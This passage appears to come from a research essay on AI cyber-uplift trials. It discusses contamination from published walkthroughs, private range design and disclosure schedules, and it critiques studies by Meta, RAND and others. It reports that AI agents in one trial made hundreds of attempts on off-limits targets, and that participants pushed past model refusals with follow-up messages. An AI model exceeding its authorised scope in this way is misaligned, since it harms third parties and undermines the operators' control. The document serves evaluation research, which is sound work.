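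The generator needs an enormous number of possible outputs so that outsiders can't find the secret network by trying every setting. The team might generate hundreds of networks and keep the one on which the model helps most. To prevent this, it can register the fingerprint of a long secret string, wait for the next public random value, and combine the string with that value to make the generator's starting number. The team can't predict the random value when it registers the fingerprint, and outsiders would need the secret string to calculate the starting number.

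Some generated networks will be broken or impossible to solve. The team should say in advance what tests a network must pass, use the first one that passes, and keep a record of those it rejected. Later models can still train on the public generator's output and learn its patterns, which is a weakness of this method.

### A public target beside the private one

A team can run part of the trial on a public range and part on a private one. Outsiders can then rebuild the public part and check the instructions, software and scoring. *ClawProBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, does something similar by reporting results on its 68 held-out scenarios separately from results on the full set.

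GOAD is a poor choice for the public half. Its solutions are widely available, and Happe and Cito concluded that targets of its difficulty leave little room to measure further progress. Any difference in results between GOAD and the private range could come from contamination, difficulty or both.

A better design is to build two new ranges to the same specification, use both in the trial, and toss a coin afterwards to decide which to publish immediately. The coin toss stops the team from choosing to publish the better one. Nobody has the solution to either range during the trial, and readers can examine one of them as soon as the results appear.

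Using a public range alongside a private one roughly doubles the building work and splits the participants. With 97 people per arm divided between two ranges, each range alone would have only about an even chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 25%, so the combined result would have to be the main one. A sound public range doesn't prove that the private one is sound, even though the same people built both.

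### Full release after retirement

In a full release, the team publishes the build files, solution, salts and cleaned logs, and readers check them against the fingerprints. This gives outsiders nearly everything a public lab would have, only later. Cleaning the logs takes real work because keystrokes and chats can contain personal details. The team should get participants' consent to this release before the trial begins.

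The main weakness of releasing the range later is that a government may have acted on the result a year earlier. The release also starts to contaminate the range, so outsiders need a model whose knowledge cutoff is earlier than the release to repeat the trial fairly. The developer may have withdrawn the original model by then, although anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model.

### Shared ranges and fixed model versions

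The RAND-led study by Paskov and colleagues contains two proposals that would make private trials easier to check. Its interviews, held in July and August 2025, covered 16 uplift studies, most of them outside cybersecurity. Three of those studies were never expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little information about how developers run their own trials.

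Some interviewees wanted a shared library of tasks, with several organisations splitting the cost. Similar results from two teams on the same range would give readers much better evidence than one team's report. However, the study uses "contamination" to mean control participants using AI, and none of its nine main challenges concerns solutions in a model's training data. Because sharing a private range makes a leak more likely, a library for cyber trials should hold many ranges, lend each to only a few teams and record every loan.

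The other proposal is for developers to keep each model version fixed throughout a study, label every change, and give researchers controlled access to old versions. Without this, a team could preserve its range and still be unable to repeat the trial.

To handle secrecy, the practitioners suggested advisory boards and tiered access, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. Tiered access suits a private range well. The public could see the results, approved researchers could see the logs, and the inspector could see the range itself.

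### A disclosure schedule for one trial

The schedule below is for an invented trial with 97 people in each arm and one private range.

| Date | What the team makes public | Who can verify what |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Main outcome, sample size, model version, web policy, lookup rules, analysis code and the range's retirement date | Anyone can later compare the paper with the plan |
| 1 March 2027 | Fingerprints of the range, solution, instructions and scoring rules, and the inspector's name | The inspector can verify that the range works and look for copied material; others can verify only the date of the fingerprints |
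| 15 March to 30 April 2027 | Notice of any repair to the range, with a new fingerprint | The inspector can verify what changed and why |
| 10 May 2027 | Number of sessions, fingerprints of all logs and the random draw of 48 | Anyone can verify the draw; the inspector can verify the scoring of those sessions |
| 1 July 2027 | Paper, description, instructions, participants' results, a spare stage and the inspector's report | Anyone can re-run the analysis or test the finding on another range |
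| July 2027 to February 2028 | A record of every further use of the range | Approved researchers can read logs or repeat the trial |
| 1 March 2028 | Build files, solution, scoring rules, salts and cleaned logs | Anyone can check the fingerprints, rebuild the range and rescore the sessions |

The team registers the plan before it registers the fingerprints because calibration may still change the range in January. It fixes the main outcome before the network is finished, so it can't choose one that suits it.

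A government deciding about the model in August 2027 can check the arithmetic itself, but it must rely on the inspector's judgment of the range and the scoring. It should therefore read the inspector's report before giving the measured uplift much weight.

If someone posts the solution in October 2027, the team should announce the leak, retire the range that day and release the remaining files early. Every participant had finished by the end of April, so the July result can still stand unless the logs show that the solution was circulating before May.

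## Checking published trials for contamination

Readers of a published trial have to judge contamination from what the researchers reported. Five questions cover most of what readers need to check. Did the target have a public solution? Could each arm search the web? Did anyone test the model for recall? Did the researchers ask participants whether they had practiced on the target before? Which way could a published solution have moved the result? Four studies are worth checking this way: a 2024 trial by Meta, RAND's trial for AISI, RAND's later retest of the same challenges with AI agents, and the November 2026 study of 40 penetration testers.

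An arm's success rate also limits how much published solutions could have biased its result, because they can't account for more successes than the arm had. If 15% of the control arm succeeded, walkthroughs can't have raised that arm's rate by more than 15 percentage points. The same limit applies to the AI arm, so, ignoring sampling error, the true uplift can't be higher than the AI arm's measured success rate, however many people in the control arm used a walkthrough. This limit is useful only when few people succeed.

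### Meta's trial on two retired machines

In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama 3 405B, then Meta's largest model, helped people hack. They recruited 62 Meta employees, half of whom had experience in offensive security. Each person spent an hour attacking a Hack The Box machine with access to a search engine, then an hour attacking a different machine with access to both a search engine and the model. The model is long out of date, but the appendix names both machines, so outsiders can check what was public about them.

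The goal was full control of the machine, with four checkpoints: finding the running services, identifying a weakness, getting in, and taking full control. Novices passed 39 checkpoints with the model and 32 without it, an increase of 22%. The 31 novices could have passed 124 checkpoints in each hour, so their pass rate rose from 26% to 31%. Experts passed 6% fewer checkpoints with the model. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts), and no novice took full control of a machine in either hour.

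The two machines, Wifinetic and Antique, both had public solutions. Hack The Box's *Wifinetic* (2023) gives a release date of 13 September 2023. The machine retired three days later, and 0xdf published a complete walkthrough, *HTB* (2023), the same day, ten months before Meta's paper. Hack The Box's *Antique* (2021) dates that machine's release to September 2021, and bitisg's *Antique writeup* includes a scan of it from June 2022. Wan and colleagues refer to "a novel cyberattack challenge", but the machines were novel only to people who hadn't already seen them.

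Participants could search the web in both hours, and the paper mentions no rule against walkthroughs. The researchers withheld the machines' names, which made solutions harder to find. However, participants attacked from Hack The Box's own ready-made computers, and one expert's feedback referred to "HTB host boxes", so at least some people knew which platform they were on. Antique imitates a particular model of HP printer, and the paper reproduces a question that one participant asked Llama about weaknesses in that printer. Searching the web for the same question plus the platform's name could well have led to a walkthrough.

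The published excerpt of Llama's answer covers general weaknesses of such printers, which is knowledge of technique. But one answer doesn't show what the model had memorized, and Wan and colleagues don't report a recall test.

Past practice is a bigger concern for the experts. The criteria for the expert group included experience with this kind of CTF, so the study favoured people who were unusually likely to have attacked the machines before. Hack The Box now lists 5,774 users who have taken full control of Wifinetic and 4,826 who have taken full control of Antique, although some did so after the trial. The researchers asked participants about their experience in offensive security but don't report asking about these two machines.

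The best evidence against heavy contamination is that none of the 31 novices finished an easy machine within an hour, with or without the model. Someone following a complete walkthrough would have a good chance of finishing in that time. With no successes among 31 people, the underlying success rate is probably below 9% (the upper 95% limit), so recall and lookup together can't have raised the novices' rate of full completion much. They could still have helped people past the earlier checkpoints, and this argument doesn't apply to the experts.

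Meta could check further for contamination by searching the participants' terminal transcripts for passwords that they used before the machine had revealed them. It already has these transcripts, which the study lead read to correct self-reported times.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* has also made Wifinetic and Antique less suitable for future trials, because its grading criteria include the passwords and the main steps of each attack. Anyone who uses either machine again should add the paper to the list of published solutions.

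### Order effects in Meta's trial

Apart from any contamination, practice may have affected the results of Meta's trial. Everyone used the model in the second hour, so techniques they learned in the first hour may have helped them. Novices were on average 9 minutes 12 seconds faster with the model on checkpoints they passed in both hours, and practice could explain some of that. Other effects worked against the model. Some sessions overran, so participants with meetings may have rushed. One person waited for the model to finish its long answers because they thought the researchers would want the full text. Seven experts did the second hour on a later day because the model went offline.

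The researchers randomised which machine each person attacked first. This balances the difference in difficulty between Wifinetic and Antique, but not the order of the two conditions. They could have balanced the order by giving half the participants the model in the first hour and the other half in the second. A third group with no model in either hour would have measured the practice effect directly. The trial would also have needed secret machines to avoid the walkthroughs.

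The published results combine the two machines, but separate results could partly distinguish the effect of practice from that of recall. For each machine, researchers could compare the people who attacked it in the first hour, without the model, to those who attacked it in the second hour, with the model. Practice should help by roughly the same amount on both machines, so if the gain was much larger on Antique, whose solutions had been online for longer, recall would be a plausible reason. Researchers could conclude little from equal gains, because the model might have memorized solutions to both machines or neither. Each group also had only about 15 people of each skill level, so even a fairly large difference could be due to chance.

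The statistical test was also rather insensitive. The researchers used a log-rank test, which compares how quickly two groups reach an event and normally treats their members as different people. The same people were in both groups here, so a paired analysis would probably have detected smaller effects.

Contamination could have raised or lowered the uplift Meta measured. The model's recall of published solutions would have helped participants only in the second hour, which would have raised the measured uplift. Participants' own lookups and past practice could have helped in both hours, which would tend to hide any benefit from the model. Meta's conclusion that the model gave no significant uplift over a search engine is fair for these two machines, but the result is much weaker evidence about a network with no published solution.

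### RAND's trial for the UK government

AISI commissioned the RAND trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Aguirre and colleagues avoided the order problem by assigning different people to each arm. They gave half of the 157 participants access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Claude.

The uplift was generally not statistically significant. The gains mentioned earlier, 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants, came from the easiest of the three attack chains. Almost nobody completed the harder two, with or without AI. Novices completed challenges 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either, and they exclude people who didn't finish.

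RAND's public summary doesn't state where the challenges came from or whether either arm could search the web. It also doesn't mention recall tests or screening for past practice on the challenges. Anyone basing a decision on the trial should first get those facts from the full report.

If hardly anyone completed the harder chains, contamination from published solutions can't have produced many completions in either arm. But results on those chains also can't show how much AI would help on a task that people sometimes finish.

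The missing facts matter a lot for the easiest chain. If the challenge was new, 18 points is a rough estimate of the true uplift for novices. Assuming half the participants were novices, or about 39 in each arm, and that 38% of them finished with AI and 20% without, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 20 points either way. If the challenge had a public solution and the control arm could search for it, the true uplift could be larger than 18 points. If recall or lookup helped mainly the AI arm, the true uplift could be smaller.

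The missing facts also matter for the comparison between novices and technical participants. RAND suggests that AI may level out differences in skill, as other studies have found. But if the challenge came from a public platform, technical participants were probably more likely to have practised on it, which would have reduced their measured uplift.

Safeguards also affected the result. Half of the people with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up messages. A model that refuses to discuss an attack can neither help with it nor recite a walkthrough of it. RAND's result therefore applies to models with their safeguards on, whereas Meta tested an unmoderated version of Llama.

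### The same challenges with AI agents

In a retest RAND published in June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real hacking knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process hung. In the original trial, nearly all participants failed the harder challenges, even with eight hours and chatbots from 2025.

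This wasn't an uplift trial, since it had no participants and no control arm. The contrast is still striking, but better models probably explain much of it, because models have also improved on unpublished targets, where public walkthroughs can't account for the progress. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two purpose-built ranges, and each generation did better than the one before. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* likewise reports that models can now solve private challenges that earlier models could not.

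The agent software probably mattered too. A person using a chatbot has to copy each command to the target and paste the result back, and may give up after a few failures. Claude Code runs the commands itself and keeps going when they fail. An agent can also process far more text in an hour than a person can exchange with a chatbot. In AISI's tests, raising a model's limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the operator needed no special skill.

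RAND changed the model and the software together, so the retest can't separate their effects. Running Claude Opus 4.1, one of the models from the original trial, in Claude Code on the same challenges would help separate them. If it solved them all, the software would be the main reason for the improvement, but if it failed the harder ones, the main reason would be the newer models.

Leakage into training data is possible but less likely to matter. The trial began in September 2025, and the retest describes AI abilities as of April 2026, so a leaked solution had at most about seven months to reach a newly trained model. Participants chatted with commercial models, including Claude, but very few completed the harder challenges, so their chats would have contained few complete solutions for a model to learn.

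Looking up a solution during the retest would have been simpler, but RAND's summary doesn't state whether the agents could search the web. An older public solution may also have existed, but then the 2025 models could have learned it too, and most participants still didn't complete the harder chains.

The case where one model used another's progress raises a different doubt, because it makes the second model look faster and cheaper than it would be on a fresh target. It can't explain how the first model made its progress. RAND treats the case as a finding about real attacks, since an agent may exploit what an earlier intruder left behind on a half-repaired system. The summary doesn't give the number of challenges affected, so any of the reported times and costs might not come from a clean start.

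Better models and agent software are therefore the most likely explanation, though the exact times and costs are somewhat uncertain. Repeating the runs on newly built targets without web access would rule out looked-up solutions and leftover progress as explanations. The original runs cost little, so this would be one of the cheapest useful experiments in the field.

The retest also makes the 2025 trial a poor guide to present risk. If novices could get the same results from Claude Code, the uplift on the harder chains would be close to 100 percentage points, because almost nobody finishes those chains unaided. Sperisen and colleagues believe anyone who can install the software could get those results. That seems plausible, but RAND's retest didn't include any novices.

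### Forty penetration testers

The November 2026 study tested people who had an agent rather than a chatbot. Yu and colleagues matched participants into 20 pairs. They gave one member of each pair Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model, and barred the other from using any language model. Everyone had eight hours and a separate copy of the same network. The network had four zones, and only the outermost could be reached from outside.

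| | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 66.0 | 26.8 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Mean number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Participants with findings on internal machines | 13 of 20 (65%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the model had both the higher score and more findings. Everyone broke into the outer zone, so the clearest difference is in how many people got further. The uplift on that measure is 50 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24 to 76 if we ignore the pairing.

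Yu and colleagues describe the network's layout but don't say who built it, whether anyone had already used it or published a solution, or whether either arm could search the web. They matched participants on general experience but don't report asking whether anyone had seen this network before.

The model answered none of the six recall questions correctly, which is some evidence against contamination but doesn't rule it out. A model that knew a third of such details would still miss all six questions about 9% of the time, and a model that remembered only the attack route might not know any of the answers.

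Of the 13 people who got inside with the model's help, 12 entered through the same application, GoFinance. Two of the three who got inside without the model used a network gateway, a route on which nobody in the AI arm succeeded. The model could have produced this pattern by repeating a memorised walkthrough, but the pattern could also arise without any memory of the network, because 20 people using the same model will tend to get similar suggestions.

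The researchers' run of the same model on its own suggests the second explanation is right. The agent made 22 valid findings and scored 76, above the average for either arm, but it never gained a foothold on any internal host. It kept working on another application, SeaCMS, in the outer zone. One participant's model also started on SeaCMS and got inside only after the participant redirected it to GoFinance. A model that had memorized the way in would probably not have needed that redirection. Along with the recall test, this makes memorization an unlikely explanation for most of the 50 points.

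It is harder to rule out that the AI arm looked up a solution. If one was online and the agent could search for it, some of the 13 successes might reflect help that wouldn't carry over to another network. The researchers could check for this, because they have 277 logs of the model's work and every participant's screen recordings. Only three people in the control arm got inside, so lookups or past practice there could have hidden at most 15 points of uplift.

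With the logs, reviewers could also check whether anyone found useful material outside the permitted network. Fifteen people with the model tested off-limits targets, making 505 attempts in total, compared with two people and 8 attempts in the arm without it. Yu and colleagues rightly treat this as a safety problem. In a trial, an agent could also stumble on a solution this way if the organisers had left one within reach.

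The agent's failure is weak evidence that AI needs a person's help to get deep into a network. Yu and colleagues ran it only once, and an agent that succeeds half the time would have a 50% chance of failing that run. They chose the model partly because it rarely refuses penetration testing tasks, and stronger models exist, including the two that solved AISI's Zero Energy range on their own.

### What a null result on a public lab can mean

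A null result on a public lab means the trial didn't detect a difference between participants with the model and those without it. If all participants could search the web, the result suggests that the model added little to what they could find there, including any published solution. It doesn't by itself show that the model would add little on a network with no published solution.

The success rates limit how far the true uplift can exceed the measured uplift. Suppose 12% of the AI arm and 10% of the control arm finish, and both samples are very large. The measured uplift is two points. The AI arm's rate on an unpublished but otherwise identical network could not be above 12%, so the true uplift could not be above 12 points. If the rates are 62% and 60%, the measured uplift is still two points, but the true uplift could be as high as 62 points. That would happen if everyone who succeeded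 in the AI arm could have done so without a walkthrough, while everyone who succeeded in the control arm needed one.

Samples in real trials are small, which weakens even the first conclusion. With 40 people in each arm and success rates of 25% and 20%, the margin of error on the difference is about 18 points. Such a trial couldn't exclude an uplift of 20 points even on a secret range, so a reader should check the confidence interval before considering contamination.

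In Meta's trial, none of the 31 novices took full control of a machine with Llama's help, so the true uplift in full completion was probably below 9 points for that model, on those machines, in one hour. Walkthroughs can't have hidden a larger effect, but time pressure in the second hour might have. The experts' result is weaker evidence because past practice could have helped them in both hours.

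A null result also applies only to the tools that people used. RAND's harder challenges were almost impossible for people with chatbots, but within months of the trial an agent could solve them in under an hour. A trial that found no uplift from a chatbot in 2025 is therefore not evidence that an agent gives none now.

### The four studies compared

In the table, "undisclosed" means that the paper doesn't provide the information, and "not in summary" means that RAND's public summary doesn't.

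| | Wan and colleagues | Aguirre and colleagues | Sperisen and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 62 people, first without the model, then with it | 157 people in randomised arms | AI agents alone, no control arm | 40 people in matched pairs |
| Public target | Yes, two retired machines with walkthroughs | Not in summary | Same challenges as RAND's trial; origin not in summary | Undisclosed |
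| Web search | Allowed with and without the model | Not in summary for either arm | Not in summary | Undisclosed for both arms |
| Recall test | Undisclosed | Not in summary | Not in summary | Six questions, none answered |
| Screening for past practice on the target | Undisclosed; general experience only | Not in summary | No participants, but one model reused another's progress | Undisclosed; general experience only |
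| Main result | Novices passed 22% more checkpoints and experts 6% fewer; neither significant | 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants on the easiest chain; generally not significant | Every challenge solved, each in under an hour, for under $20 in total | 65% got inside with the model and 15% without |
| Possible bias from contamination | Upward from recall, downward from lookups and past practice | Either way on the easiest chain, small on the harder ones | Agents look too fast and cheap, and too capable if they found a solution | Upward if the AI arm looked up a solution; downward by at most 15 points |
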